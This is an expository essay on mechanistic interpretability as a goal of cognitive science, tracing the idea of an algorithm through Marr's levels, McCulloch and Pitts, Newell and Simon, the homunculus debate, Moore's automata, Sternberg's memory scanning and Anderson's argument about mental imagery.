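# Recovering algorithms from inside neural networks as a goal of cognitive science

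## What it means to find an algorithm inside a network

Cognitive science studies the mind as a system that processes information. It took shape in the second half of the twentieth century, drawing on psychology, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience and the new field of computer science. One of its early ambitions was to explain what people and animals do without mentalistic words such as "believes", "remembers" or "plans". Descriptions that use these words are often true and usually useful, but explaining a child's correct sums by saying that the child knows arithmetic mostly repeats the observation. Cognitive scientists wanted to identify the steps that produce the sums and the parts of the child that carry them out.

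That ambition now also extends to artificial neural networks, which are computer systems that learn a task from examples. They can translate, write programs and prove theorems, although nobody wrote down the steps they use. Researchers who try to recover those steps from a trained network call their field mechanistic interpretability.

### What "it knows how to add" leaves open

We can accept that a child, a shop till or a language model (a network that produces text) knows how to add without knowing which function it computes, what steps it follows, or which of its parts carry out those steps.

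A function, in the mathematical sense, pairs each input with one output. Addition pairs (3, 4) with 7 and (40, 2) with 42, and the function is just the complete list of such pairs. Saying that a system knows how to do something, in the everyday sense, does not settle which function it computes. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. The model was correct 97% of the time when the right answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in ordinary text. People could disagree about whether GPT-4 knows how to count, but it does not compute the function that pairs each list with its length.

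An algorithm is a finite sequence of defined steps that turns an input into an output. School addition is the standard example. *The Computational Theory of Mind*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes the condition that following the steps takes no special ingenuity. Different algorithms can compute the same function. Michael Dawson, in LibreTexts' *Algorithms from Artifacts*, gives the example of sorting, where describing the available methods takes hundreds of pages. A correct sum is therefore weak evidence of the method used to compute it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) considers how Claude, the company's language model, might add two numbers. Claude might have memorised enormous tables of sums, use the longhand method, or do something that no school teaches.

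How finely to divide an algorithm into steps is partly a matter of choice. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly replaces the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller. One textbook version gets that remainder by repeated subtraction, while another has only the instruction to take the remainder. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, points out that any program that carries out the first version also carries out the second, but not vice versa, because there are other ways to get a remainder. One program therefore implements many algorithms, some less detailed than others, and anyone who refers to *the* algorithm inside a system has already chosen a level of detail.

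An algorithm's steps also need representations to work on. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. All three carry the same information, but Arabic numerals make it easy to spot a power of ten, binary makes it easy to spot a power of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. Inside a network, a representation is a pattern of numbers that carries information about something and that later processing uses. A pattern that correlates with something but has no effect on later processing is not a representation.

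A mechanism is a set of organised components whose causal interactions produce a behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates organisation by contrasting a heap of sand, whose grains can be swapped freely, with a mantel clock, whose parts cannot. It also uses a flagpole to show that good prediction is not always explanation. The pole's height can be calculated from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow is not the reason the pole is that tall. Similarly, a formula could predict every answer a network gives without explaining why the network gives it.

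### Marr's three levels

The usual way to distinguish these matters comes from David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four levels of description. By 1982 he had reduced them to three, which he introduced using the example of a supermarket cash register.

At the computational level, one asks what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the till, or on whether the customer sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. A customer who returns an item for a refund should have spent nothing on it overall. Marr held that these four demands define addition,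 which is a little too strong, since arithmetic on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2, also meets them. One can still use his style of argument, starting from the problem and working out what any solution must be like before opening the machine.

The algorithmic level covers the representation and the steps. A register that uses Arabic numerals can add the rightmost digits first and carry a one when the sum exceeds 9. If it stores numbers in binary, it needs a different rule for carrying. The implementational level is the physical medium, which may be cogs, transistors or the nervous system of a child with a pencil. The child and the register may well share an algorithm even though they have no physical parts in common. Marr also gave the example of a noughts and crosses machine that two engineers built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It used the same standard unbeatable method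 that people had programmed into ordinary computers.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, so someone can know one without knowing the others. For example, Dawson's book *Understanding Cognitive Science* includes the instruction table of a simple imaginary computer. Readers can work through it with pencil and paper, turning one string of symbols into another. They can follow every step but cannot tell that the steps add two numbers until they read further. Marr thought the computational level was the most important, and compared studying only neurons to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers.

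### What a neural network is

A neural network is made of simple connected units that do arithmetic. Each unit holds a number called its activation, and each connection between two units has a number called its weight. A unit computes its activation by multiplying each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adding up the results, and applying a fixed rule, the activation function, to the total. For example, if the rule has a sharp threshold at 0.65, a total of 0.7 gives an activation of 1 and a total of 0.2 gives 0.

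In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, each input unit stands for a feature such as "has hooves" or "swims", and each output unit stands for an animal. With 100 units in each layer there are already 10,000 weights, far too many to set by hand. Training sets them. It begins with random weights, presents an example, compares the output with the desired one, and nudges every weight a little. One early recipe, the delta rule, is

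change in weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × input activation.

If an output unit should have been at 1 but was at 0.2, the input activation was 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight goes up by 0.08. Training repeats this step for every example in the collection, usually many times. Most networks also have hidden units, which sit between input and output. No one specifies what a hidden unit should stand for. Backpropagation, a method from 1986, estimates how much each hidden unit contributed to the error and adjusts its incoming weights accordingly, so the unit takes on whatever role reduces the error.

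Current language models are networks of this kind with billions of weights. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes their design, the transformer. The software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a list of numbers. A step called attention then moves information between positions in the text, so the numbers for "bat" can change if "baseball" came earlier. During the main phase of training, the model's only task is to predict the next token.

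### Why readable numbers do not reveal the algorithm

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs we know but whose workings we do not understand. Dawson uses the term for devices whose insides nobody can observe, and psychologists long had to treat the living brain as one. By contrast, anyone who has a neural network's file can print every weight and record every activation for any input. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, still count all but the very simplest networks as black boxes, because people cannot work out what operations a network performs just by inspecting these numbers.

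A trained network is hard to understand because nobody had its algorithm beforehand, not simply because it is large. In *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*, Huybrechs (2025) built by hand a network that sorts 16,384 numbers exactly. It has 107 layers and 112 billion weights and other adjustable numbers, and he understands all of it because he started from a known sorting algorithm and translated each comparison into units. The translation uses the fact that the larger of two numbers x and y equals ReLU(x − y) + y, where ReLU is an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Only 15.4 million of the 112 billion numbers differ from zero, but that is still far too many to make sense of by reading, and the network would be a black box to anyone who received the file without the explanation.

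The algorithm of a trained network depends on its weights, not just its source code. The code for a transformer is a short list of matrix multiplications and related operations. The same code produces gibberish with random weights and answers questions with trained ones, so the difference must be in the weights.

The training rule is not the network's algorithm either. The same rule, such as the delta rule, can train one network to name animals and another to add. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that developers design the rules of training "but not the specific behaviors that emerge". Davies and Khakzar note that some writers have placed the training procedure at Marr's algorithmic level. That is a reasonable way to describe how a network came about, but it does not describe what the finished network does with an input.

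A network's complete calculation, including every multiplication with its actual weights, is formally an algorithm, as Seiller grants. He objects that it is uninformative, because people want an algorithm to be a succinct and intelligible description, and this one is as long as what it describes.

### Two procedures with the same outputs

*Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) gives a small example of a network that has learned to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. The network might double the input and then add two (2x + 2), or it might add one and then double the result (2(x + 1)).

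| Input x | Double it | Then add 2 | Add 1 | Then double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The two expressions are equal for every x, so no input will make them produce different outputs. Their halfway values differ, except when x is 1. Raising the halfway value by 1 also affects them differently, increasing the first procedure's answer by 1 and the second's by 2.

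A network with one hidden unit h can compute 2x + 2 by either procedure if each unit can add a constant to its total. If h = 2x and the output is h + 2, the network doubles first. If h = x + 1 and the output is 2h, it adds first. If h = 3x + 1 and the output is ⅔h + 4⁄3, the network still computes 2x + 2, but its intermediate value belongs to neither procedure. Training corrects errors in the output, and all three networks make none, so the error does not favour the first two. In a real network, the intermediate value may also be spread over thousands of units.

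### The goal and its difficulties

Finding an algorithm inside a network means identifying the function the network computes on a task, the steps and representations it uses, and the parts that carry out each step. Altering a part should have the effect expected from altering the corresponding step. OpenAI researchers have done this on a small scale. They trained a language model on Python code while forcing most of its weights to zero, then studied how it closes a quotation with the right mark, single or double. They isolated a handful of connections that detect which mark opened the string and copy its type to the end. These connections still completed the task when the rest of the model was removed, and the model failed without them. The model was far smaller than commercial ones, and most of its computation remained unexplained.

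Attempts to find an algorithm inside a network repeatedly raise three questions: whether there is one to find, how anyone would know that it was the network's own, and what we could learn from it about minds.

One reason to doubt that there is an algorithm to find is mathematical. Seiller calls an algorithm for a program of size n succinct if its size is at most f(n), where f grows more slowly than n. The share of programs with a succinct algorithm falls towards zero as n grows, since there are too few short descriptions to cover them all. This does not rule out succinct algorithms in trained networks, because the result concerns programs in general and training does not choose weights at random. A network that copes with examples it was not trained on has presumably learned some regularity, and Seiller leaves open whether such networks have succinct algorithms. Morrison lists more pessimistic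 philosophers and neuroscientists, from Patricia Churchland in 1986 onwards, who deny that algorithms are the right way to understand networks at all.

An algorithm that fits a network may be the analyst's rather than the network's own. The mathematical theory of computation can't settle which it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that the theory deals with abstract objects and leaves aside what it takes for a brain or a chip to run a computation. According to Morrison, the standard proposal is that the network must have parts that correspond to the algorithm's steps. But the hidden unit with the value 3x + 1 shows that the answer then depends on what counts as correspondence. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by ⅔ gives 2x, while adding 2 and dividing by 3 gives x + 1, so an analyst who may rescale at will can find either procedure in the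 same unit. Morrison prefers to decide by how quickly the network learns other tables, while most researchers in the field prefer to intervene on the parts.

The hope of learning about minds from networks rests on the independence of Marr's levels. If the same algorithm can run in neurons, silicon or Tinkertoys, then a network and a brain might share one, and the network is much easier to examine. But they might just as well compute the same function in different ways, as 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) do. Finding a network that adds by the longhand method would prove that simple connected units can learn longhand addition from examples, but we would still have to study children to learn whether they add that way.

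## 1943 to 1978: replacing mental terms with programs

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists tried to explain behaviour without mentioning the mind. John B. Watson, who launched behaviourism in the United States in 1913, and later B. F. Skinner thought that psychology should study what anyone can observe, which is what happens to an animal and what it does next. Skinner relied on a version of the law of effect, by which rewarded actions become more frequent. He could say that a rat presses a lever more often if pressing it brings food, without mentioning what the rat believes or wants.

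Some philosophers held their own form of behaviourism, in which talk about minds is really talk about behaviour. The alternative seemed to be dualism, the view that minds are made of something non-physical. In his book *Psychological Explanation* (1968), extracted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor points out that one can avoid dualism without becoming a behaviourist. Mental states might be inner causes of behaviour and still be physical.

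The law of effect also could not explain how people often reject a bad idea before acting on it, because it selects only among actions that an animal has already performed. In *Brainstorms*, a collection first published in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argues that evolution would favour creatures that could test possible actions internally. He also points out that Skinner both allows and rejects talk of such inner trials, sometimes on the same page. A psychologist who allows them has to explain how they work.

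### Neurons that compute logic

In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, showed that networks of very simple idealised neurons can compute any statement built from "and", "or" and "not". Each neuron is either on or off at each tick of a clock. It turns on if enough of its excitatory inputs, and none of its inhibitory inputs, were on at the previous tick. With two excitatory inputs, A and B, and a threshold of two, the neuron computes "A and B". With a threshold of one it computes "A or B". If A excites it and B inhibits it, it computes "A and not B". The remaining statements can be computed by wiring such units together and, where necessary, keeping one permanently on.

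This established that parts with no understanding of logic can carry out logical operations if they have the right connections. It left open whether brains work the same way, since real neurons are much messier.

### A program as a theory of a person

Unlike McCulloch and Pitts, who started from neurons, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) started from behaviour. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, they proposed that explaining a piece of problem solving means giving a program that produces it. Such a theory specifies memories that hold symbols, primitive processes that act on the symbols, and rules for combining the processes into a program. Each primitive process must be definite enough for some known physical mechanism to carry it out, though not necessarily a mechanism in the brain. They denied that they were comparing brains to computers. In their view, a program describes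 a person's behaviour much as a differential equation describes an electrical circuit, and the computer is used only to work out what the theory predicts.

Newell and colleagues' example was the Logic Theorist, a program that searches for proofs in elementary logic. They gave it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic, and had it try to prove the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter in order. Once it had proved a theorem, it could use that theorem in later proofs. It proved 38 of them, about half in under a minute each. They then wiped the proved theorems from its memory and gave it Theorem 2.12 on its own. It failed, although it had earlier proved that theorem in about ten seconds. With Theorem 2.03 as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. Hints and a good order of problems help people too, and they took this similarity as evidence that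 the program resembled a human solver.

Newell and colleagues knew the standard objection that two systems can do the same thing in different ways. They replied that the only rival theory that could do the task was an exhaustive search, which might take thousands of years to find proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes. This is a good reply to anyone who thought that solving problems took some mysterious extra ingredient. It is much weaker as evidence that people follow these particular steps, because Newell and colleagues had built the program to prove theorems and had not fitted it to human data.

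### One student thinking aloud

To get closer to the steps people use, Newell and Simon asked them to think aloud while solving problems. Researchers call the transcript a protocol. Newell and colleagues regarded thinking aloud as behaviour, like circling an answer on a test. The subject does not have to offer any theory of his own mind, which distinguishes the method from the introspection that behaviourists distrusted.

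In 1961 Newell and Simon published part of a protocol from a student who had a list of rules for rewriting logical expressions. He had to turn

(if R then not P) and (if not R then Q)

into

not (not Q and P).

Three of the rules matter here. Rule 6 makes "if A then B" and "not A or B" interchangeable. Rule 7 merges "(A or B) and (A or C)" into "A or (B and C)". Rule 8 reduces "A and B" to either "A" alone or "B" alone.

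They compared his remarks with a record of the steps taken by the General Problem Solver, their successor to the Logic Theorist. This program compares its current expression with the target expression, finds a difference, and looks up a rule that reduces differences of that kind. If the rule does not fit the current expression, the program records a new goal of changing the expression until the rule fits.

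| What the student said, in paraphrase | What the program did |
|---|---|
| He could use rule 8 to keep one half, but then he would lose P or Q. | It applied rule 8 and kept the left half, which lacks Q. It rejected that, tried the right half, which lacks P, and rejected that too. |
| He wants to get rid of the "ifs". He will use rule 6 on both halves and see whether rule 7 then fits. | It tried rule 7, which needs an "or" in each half. It applied rule 6 to the left half and then to the right, giving "(not R or not P) and (R or Q)". |
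| Rule 7 almost fits, but one R needs a "not". | It found that R had a "not" in only one half, and recorded the goal of changing this. |
| He should have used rule 6 on the left half only. He goes back and does so, but now the remaining "if" blocks rule 7. | It applied rule 6 to the right half again, which brought back the "if" and blocked rule 7. |

At this point both the student and the program were stuck. The program had gone wrong in the same places as the student, which is an impressive match, though not a perfect one. The student treated the two halves together, while the program took them one at a time. He also went back and changed an earlier decision, whereas the program could reach the same expression only by undoing its last step. Still, the program accounts for the student dropping rule 8 without ever writing down the result. The law of effect does not easily explain this, because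 there was no action for anyone to reward or punish.

Matching remarks to steps by hand leaves the researcher a lot of room for interpretation. *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) describes an attempt to automate this work with PAS-I, a program that turned a person's remarks into a description of how their knowledge changed during the task.

### The little man in the head

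A critic could say that all this just explains the mind by assuming another mind inside it. Suppose the student notices that Q would be missing because something inside him reads the expression and notices that Q is not there. Then we have to explain how that inner agent notices, and the same explanation would put another agent inside it. Philosophers call such an inner agent a homunculus, or little man.

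Dennett gives the general argument and calls it Hume's Problem, after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Psychology has to assume inner representations, but nothing represents anything except to someone who uses it. The user must understand the representation and so must have beliefs and goals, which psychology also has to explain. The explanation is therefore circular or never ends. Hume tried to do without a user by having ideas trigger one another through association, which Dennett thinks could never have worked.

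Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, defended the little man with a deliberately silly story about tying one's shoes. The little man keeps a library in the head. He takes down the volume on shoe-tying, reads the first instruction, and pushes a button labeled with the same words. Wheels and levers then move the hand. Fodor replied to the critics that the instructions are what explain the behavior. The little man only stands in for mechanisms that nobody can yet describe, and Fodor admitted that he knew of no correct theory of them. But the story does start to divide up the little man's job. He calls a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, who has workers for smaller jobs such as bending the fingers of the left hand.

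Dennett added that the workers must get stupider at every level, and pointed out that programmers already work this way. They divide a task that seems to need intelligence, such as answering questions in English, among parts that they describe as if they were clerks. They then divide each clerk's job among duller clerks, until the clerks only have to pick the larger of two numbers and a machine can replace them. If the program runs, there can't be an intelligent clerk left inside it. Dennett also noticed a trade-off between a representation and its user. The raw pattern of light on the retina takes a very clever reader to interpret, but the reader can be duller if earlier stages have already done much of the interpreting.

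Robert Cummins reached a similar position in *Functional Analysis* (1975). He argued that a thing's function explains what the larger system can do, whereas a common view was that it explains why the thing is there. Some freshwater protozoans, for example, avoid bursting because they have a sac that expels excess water. Pigeons' wings would still explain how pigeons fly even if flying no longer helped them survive. Functional analysis applies to noticing as well as to flying. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, a later paper on the theory, describes the method as decomposing a system's capacity into simpler capacities with a particular organisation.

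### From noticing to threshold units

Suppose the student considers keeping only "if R then not P" and notices that Q would be missing. He could do this as follows.

1. To notice a missing letter, one worker reads out the letters of the target, Q and P. Another searches for each of them in the expression. A third reports any letter that the search did not find.
2. To search for a letter, a worker moves along the letters of the expression, compares each with the one he wants, and stops at a match or at the end.
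3. To compare two letters, a worker uses a code in which P is 00, Q is 01 and R is 10. He compares the first digits and then the second digits. If either pair differs, so do the letters.
4. To compare two digits, a and b, three of McCulloch and Pitts's neurons are enough. One computes "a and not b", another computes "b and not a", and the third turns on if either of these is on.

Q differs from R in both digits and from P in the second, so the search reaches the end without a match, and the report is that Q is missing. Moving along the letters and stopping at the right moment require more units of the same kind, with loops that serve as memory. None of the units understands what a letter is or what the student is trying to do. This proves only that noticing *could* work this way, since nobody has checked whether the student's brain contains such a mechanism.

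### Four claims that people call reduction

Saying that the example reduces noticing to threshold units is ambiguous, because people use "reduction" for at least four claims, and someone who accepts one may well reject the others.

The most modest claim, decomposition, is that one can explain a capacity by simpler capacities and their organisation. Newell and Simon, Fodor, Dennett and Cummins all accept this.

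Identification is the claim that each kind of mental state is a kind of physical state. The philosophers U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart defended versions of it in the 1950s. In its strong form, for every mental term M there is a physical term P such that, for every x,

x is M if and only if x is P.

If each kind of mental event were a kind of physical event, everyone who notices a missing letter would have the same physical condition in their brain. Dennett thinks the search for such a condition is hopeless, and compares it to looking for a physical feature common to a grandfather clock, a digital watch and a sundial that all show ten o'clock. He accepts the much weaker claim that each individual mental event is a physical event. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam suggested that people who share a belief share a state of an abstract computing machine, whatever they are made of. Dennett rejects this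 too, because there is little reason to expect two people with different lives to be running the same program.

Elimination is the claim that mental terms are mistaken and science should drop them. From the 1980s, Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a false theory, which neuroscience will probably replace. Watson and Skinner also wanted a psychology without such terms, mainly because nobody can observe what they refer to. Decomposition does not support elimination, because explaining how someone could notice that Q is missing, as the worked example does, gives no reason to conclude that nobody notices anything.

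Finally, one can keep mental terms as a useful summary. Dennett proposes that a person believes snow is white if we can predict their behaviour by attributing that belief to them. We then need rules for applying mental terms and a record of successful predictions, but we don't need to translate the terms into physics or programming, a kind of reduction he calls "a mistaken goal". Fodor wanted more than a summary because he thought beliefs are real inner states that cause behaviour.

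Replacing mental terms with programs requires only breaking mental processes into steps. A mental term such as "noticed" can still describe what we are explaining, as long as the explanation itself doesn't use it.

### Whether the parts must be stupider than the whole

In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Carrie Figdor argues that it is not a fallacy to explain a mental capacity by attributing the same capacity to a part, which philosophers call the homuncular fallacy. Scientists often attribute the same activity to a whole and to its parts, and they learn something by doing so. For example, a piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate. Planets and atomic nuclei both rotate, and this isn't mysterious because we have seen spinning tops and have equations that determine whether something is rotating.

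Figdor thinks psychology is now in the same position with some mental capacities. One of her examples is temporal difference learning, a model in which a learner uses each new prediction to correct the one before it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed it in 1981 from data on animal learning, suggested that it might apply to groups of neurons as well as to whole animals. Two decades later, other researchers used it to simulate real patterns of neural activity. If the same equations fit a dog and its neurons, Figdor sees no reason to insist that only the dog really predicts. Dennett answers that neurons have only a "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" version of the capacity. She objects that this makes his theory immune to evidence, since its defenders can always relabel whatever scientists find in the parts.

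The critic is right that repetition does not by itself make an explanation empty. But her own example also ends the regress, because the equations specify how to predict using additions and subtractions, which require no understanding. If we knew only that neurons predict, and not how, her complaint would stand. So the parts need not be stupider at every level, as Dennett thought they must, but the explanation must eventually reach steps that anything could carry out.

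In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) still considers the strategy "basically right" but regrets having compared the parts to a committee. He now thinks neurons compete for energy and raw materials, which is nothing like the orderly reporting in a flow chart. He still considers neurons unintelligent and believes a machine could replace any one of them.

### Complete explanation or sketch of a mechanism

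The letter search doesn't specify where in the student's brain anything happens. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches* (2011) that a functional analysis like this one is a mechanistic explanation with some of the structure missing. In their view, psychologists and neuroscientists are describing the same mechanisms, and neuroscientists can fill in what psychologists leave out.

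Daniel Weiskopf, in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, replies that a psychological model can be complete without any of this. He discusses Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, in which a central executive works with separate stores for speech sounds and for visual and spatial material. The boxes and arrows in its diagram stand for components and the flow of information between them, and the length of an arrow means nothing. Position does matter in a diagram of an ion channel in a cell membrane, because the channel would not work if its molecules were arranged differently. Economists likewise explain how a central bank affects lending without asking where the financial system is. Weiskopf grants that most psychological models are sketchy, but he thinks psychologists can improve them with more psychology, for instance by finding out what format a memory store uses. Studying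 the neurons answers the further question of how each component works.

Piccinini and Craver allow that the parts of a mechanism may be so spread out that nobody could describe them tidily. Weiskopf thinks this concession defeats their argument, because "mechanism" then covers any complex physical system. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* also objects that Piccinini and Craver defend a claim about what functional analyses *are* with reasons about what such analyses *should be*. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, agrees with them that leaving out structure does not create a separate kind of explanation. But functional analysis also depends on the structure of the task, and she argues that it is distinct if what a task is does not depend on any mechanism.

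The two sides partly agree about the letter search. If the student's brain checks all the letters at once, the analysis is wrong, and careful timing might show this without anyone looking inside his head. If it checks them one by one but compares them without threshold units, only the lowest level of the analysis is wrong, and the rest still explains why he dropped rule 8. Weiskopf accepts that evidence from the brain can count against a psychological model. But he denies that a model consistent with such evidence is incomplete until someone finds the parts that do the searching and comparing.

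## 1956 to 1984: what behaviour alone reveals about the algorithm

Checking the letters one by one gives the same answer as checking them all at once, so it is hard to tell which method the student's brain uses. If we can't look inside the brain, the only evidence is what the student does. In 1956 Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out how much such evidence can reveal about a simple machine.

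### Two boxes with a button and a lamp

Moore's paper, *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, is about devices that have a fixed number of internal states and that computer scientists now call finite automata. An experimenter presses one of a few buttons. The device moves to a new state, which depends on the button and the previous state, and shows an output that depends on the new state. The experimenter may use earlier outputs to choose the next button but may not open the device.

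For example, suppose two boxes each have one button and one lamp. Box A has two states, 0 and 1, and every press moves it from one to the other. Box B has four states, 0 to 3, and every press moves it to the next one, or from 3 back to 0. In both boxes, the lamp is on when the state is odd.

| Presses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of box A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
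| State of box B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp on both boxes | off | on | off | on | off | on |

The lamps will match however long the experimenter goes on. Box A keeps track only of whether the number of presses is odd, while box B counts to four. A has the fewest states of any machine that behaves like B. Moore proved that if a machine can get from any of its states to any other, there is exactly one smallest machine that behaves the same way, apart from the names of its states. Experiments can therefore lead to A without showing whether the box really is A.

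Even finding the smallest machine requires assuming a limit on the box's number of states. A lamp that has alternated for a thousand presses might go dark for good at the next one, and no finite series of presses alone can rule this out. But if we know that the box has at most ten states, ten presses are enough to rule it out. Counting the start, we have then observed the box at eleven moments, so it must have been in the same state at least twice, and from then on it can only repeat the same loop. Moore proved a similar result for machines with several buttons, though the experiment may have to be extremely long.

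Pressing buttons also changes the machine. Moore described a four-state machine in which one button distinguishes state 1 from state 2 but sends states 1 and 3 to the same state, while the other distinguishes 1 from 3 but sends 1 and 2 to the same state. The first press therefore destroys some of the evidence about where the machine started, whichever button the experimenter chooses. Psychologists have much the same problem, because solving a puzzle changes how a person approaches it the next time.

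### Timing a search through memory

Moore's experimenter records only the output. People also take a measurable time to answer, and that time might depend on the steps they go through. Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, used response time to study how people search a short list they have just memorised. Eight students each saw a list of one to six digits, shown one at a time for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if it had been in the list and another if it had not. Students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials, so the informative differences were in speed.

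The average time rose in an almost perfectly straight line:

average time in milliseconds = 397 + 38 × number of digits in the list.

In a second experiment, six students kept the same list in mind for a long run of trials, and the slope was again 38 milliseconds per digit. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time. The other 397 milliseconds are spent seeing the digit, pulling the lever, and doing anything else that doesn't depend on the list's length. People make the comparisons about four times as fast as they can say digits silently to themselves, so the comparisons are probably not the silent rehearsal that the students reported.

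The line was also about equally steep whether or not the test digit was in the list. If people stopped at a match, they would need *s* comparisons when the digit was missing from a list of *s* digits, but only (*s* + 1)/2 on average when it was present, so the line for present digits would be half as steep. Sternberg inferred that people go through the whole list even after finding a match. Searching the whole list could save time if checking for a match is slower than making a comparison, because people would have to check only once, at the end.

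People might instead compare the test digit with all the remembered digits at once. The time could still rise with the length of the list, because people can't answer until the slowest comparison finishes, and the slowest of six tends to be slower than the slowest of two. Sternberg calculated an upper limit for this effect, and the students' times rose faster than that limit. But his calculation assumes the comparisons do not affect one another. If they share a limited capacity, each one slows down as the list gets longer, and the limit no longer applies.

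The following table gives the average time, in milliseconds, that four methods would spend on comparisons if one comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average. The columns for the two parallel methods assume that an unfinished comparison has the same chance of finishing in the next millisecond, however long it has been running.

| Digits in the list | One at a time, whole list | One at a time, stopping at a match | All at once, independent | All at once, shared capacity |
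|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 76 | 57 | 57 | 76 |
| 4 | 152 | 95 | 79 | 152 |
| 6 | 228 | 133 | 93 | 228 |

With six digits and a shared capacity, each comparison starts at a sixth of full speed, and the first finishes after 38 milliseconds on average. The other five then run at a fifth of full speed, so the next finishes another 38 milliseconds later, and so on until all six are done at 228 milliseconds. If the one-at-a-time comparisons vary in the same way, both methods also produce the same spread of times, so even the full record of reaction times would not distinguish the two methods.

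James Townsend, a psychologist who studied such models in the 1970s, later devised experiments that distinguish many serial models from parallel ones. According to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, Sternberg reviewed the alternatives in 2016 and still thought a serial search of the whole list was the best explanation. He may well be right, but the straight line alone does not establish it.

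### Anderson's argument about mental images

John Anderson, then a psychologist at Yale, thought the problem went far beyond memory search. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), he took up a dispute about what people have in their heads when they picture something. Some psychologists believed that people store visual information in a picture-like form, and others that they store it as propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson argued that behaviour could not settle the dispute, because a theorist can always make up for a change in the representation by changing the processes that use it.

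Suppose that a theory has three processes. E encodes a stimulus as a representation, T transforms one representation into another, and D turns a representation into a response. The response to a stimulus S is then D(T(E(S))). Now take a different form of representation, and a rule f that translates each representation of the old kind into its own counterpart of the new kind, with f⁻¹ translating back. A rival theory can use these processes:

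- E\*(S) = f(E(S))
- T\*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))
- D\*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

In the rival theory, each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, so the response is again D(T(E(S))). Its steps also match those of the original theory, so it predicts the same reaction times if we assume that each step takes as long as its counterpart.

Anderson's main example shows that the rival can do this without translating everything back into pictures, doing the work there, and translating the result, which would seem like cheating. Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard had shown people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. People took longer the further the letter was from upright. The mind might hold a grid of filled and empty squares and turn it by a small angle at a time, or it might hold a list of statements about the letter's lines, including the angle of its axis, and change that angle by the same small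 amount at a time. If each step covers 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 120 degrees takes twelve steps either way. Anderson thought that changing the number in small steps, instead of just subtracting 120, was no more arbitrary than assuming that a mental picture turns slowly.

The argument requires that f keep different representations different. If people can tell two letters apart, a theory that encodes both in the same way is wrong, whatever its later processes do. Behaviour can therefore rule out representations that lose distinctions people can make. Anderson also thought models were worth building and testing, since an experiment that refutes one model refutes every model equivalent to it.

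Anderson considered other grounds for choosing between theories, but they conflicted. A theory with a single code for all information is simpler. However, programmers had added arrays and strings to the language LISP because using lists for everything was inefficient, which suggested to him that an efficient mind would have separate codes for pictures, words and abstract statements. He allowed that physiological evidence might in principle decide the matter, but thought this unlikely.

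Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusion, and that different representations can lead to qualitatively different performance. Zenon Pylyshyn, a psychologist on the propositional side of the dispute, thought that Anderson's standard would make every science indeterminate. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, pointed out that one could go on believing in a flat earth by adjusting the laws of physics to fit each observation. A theory that needs changing after every observation explains nothing. This is a good answer to someone who keeps patching a theory, but it helps little with the tilted letter, where neither account needs more patching than the other.

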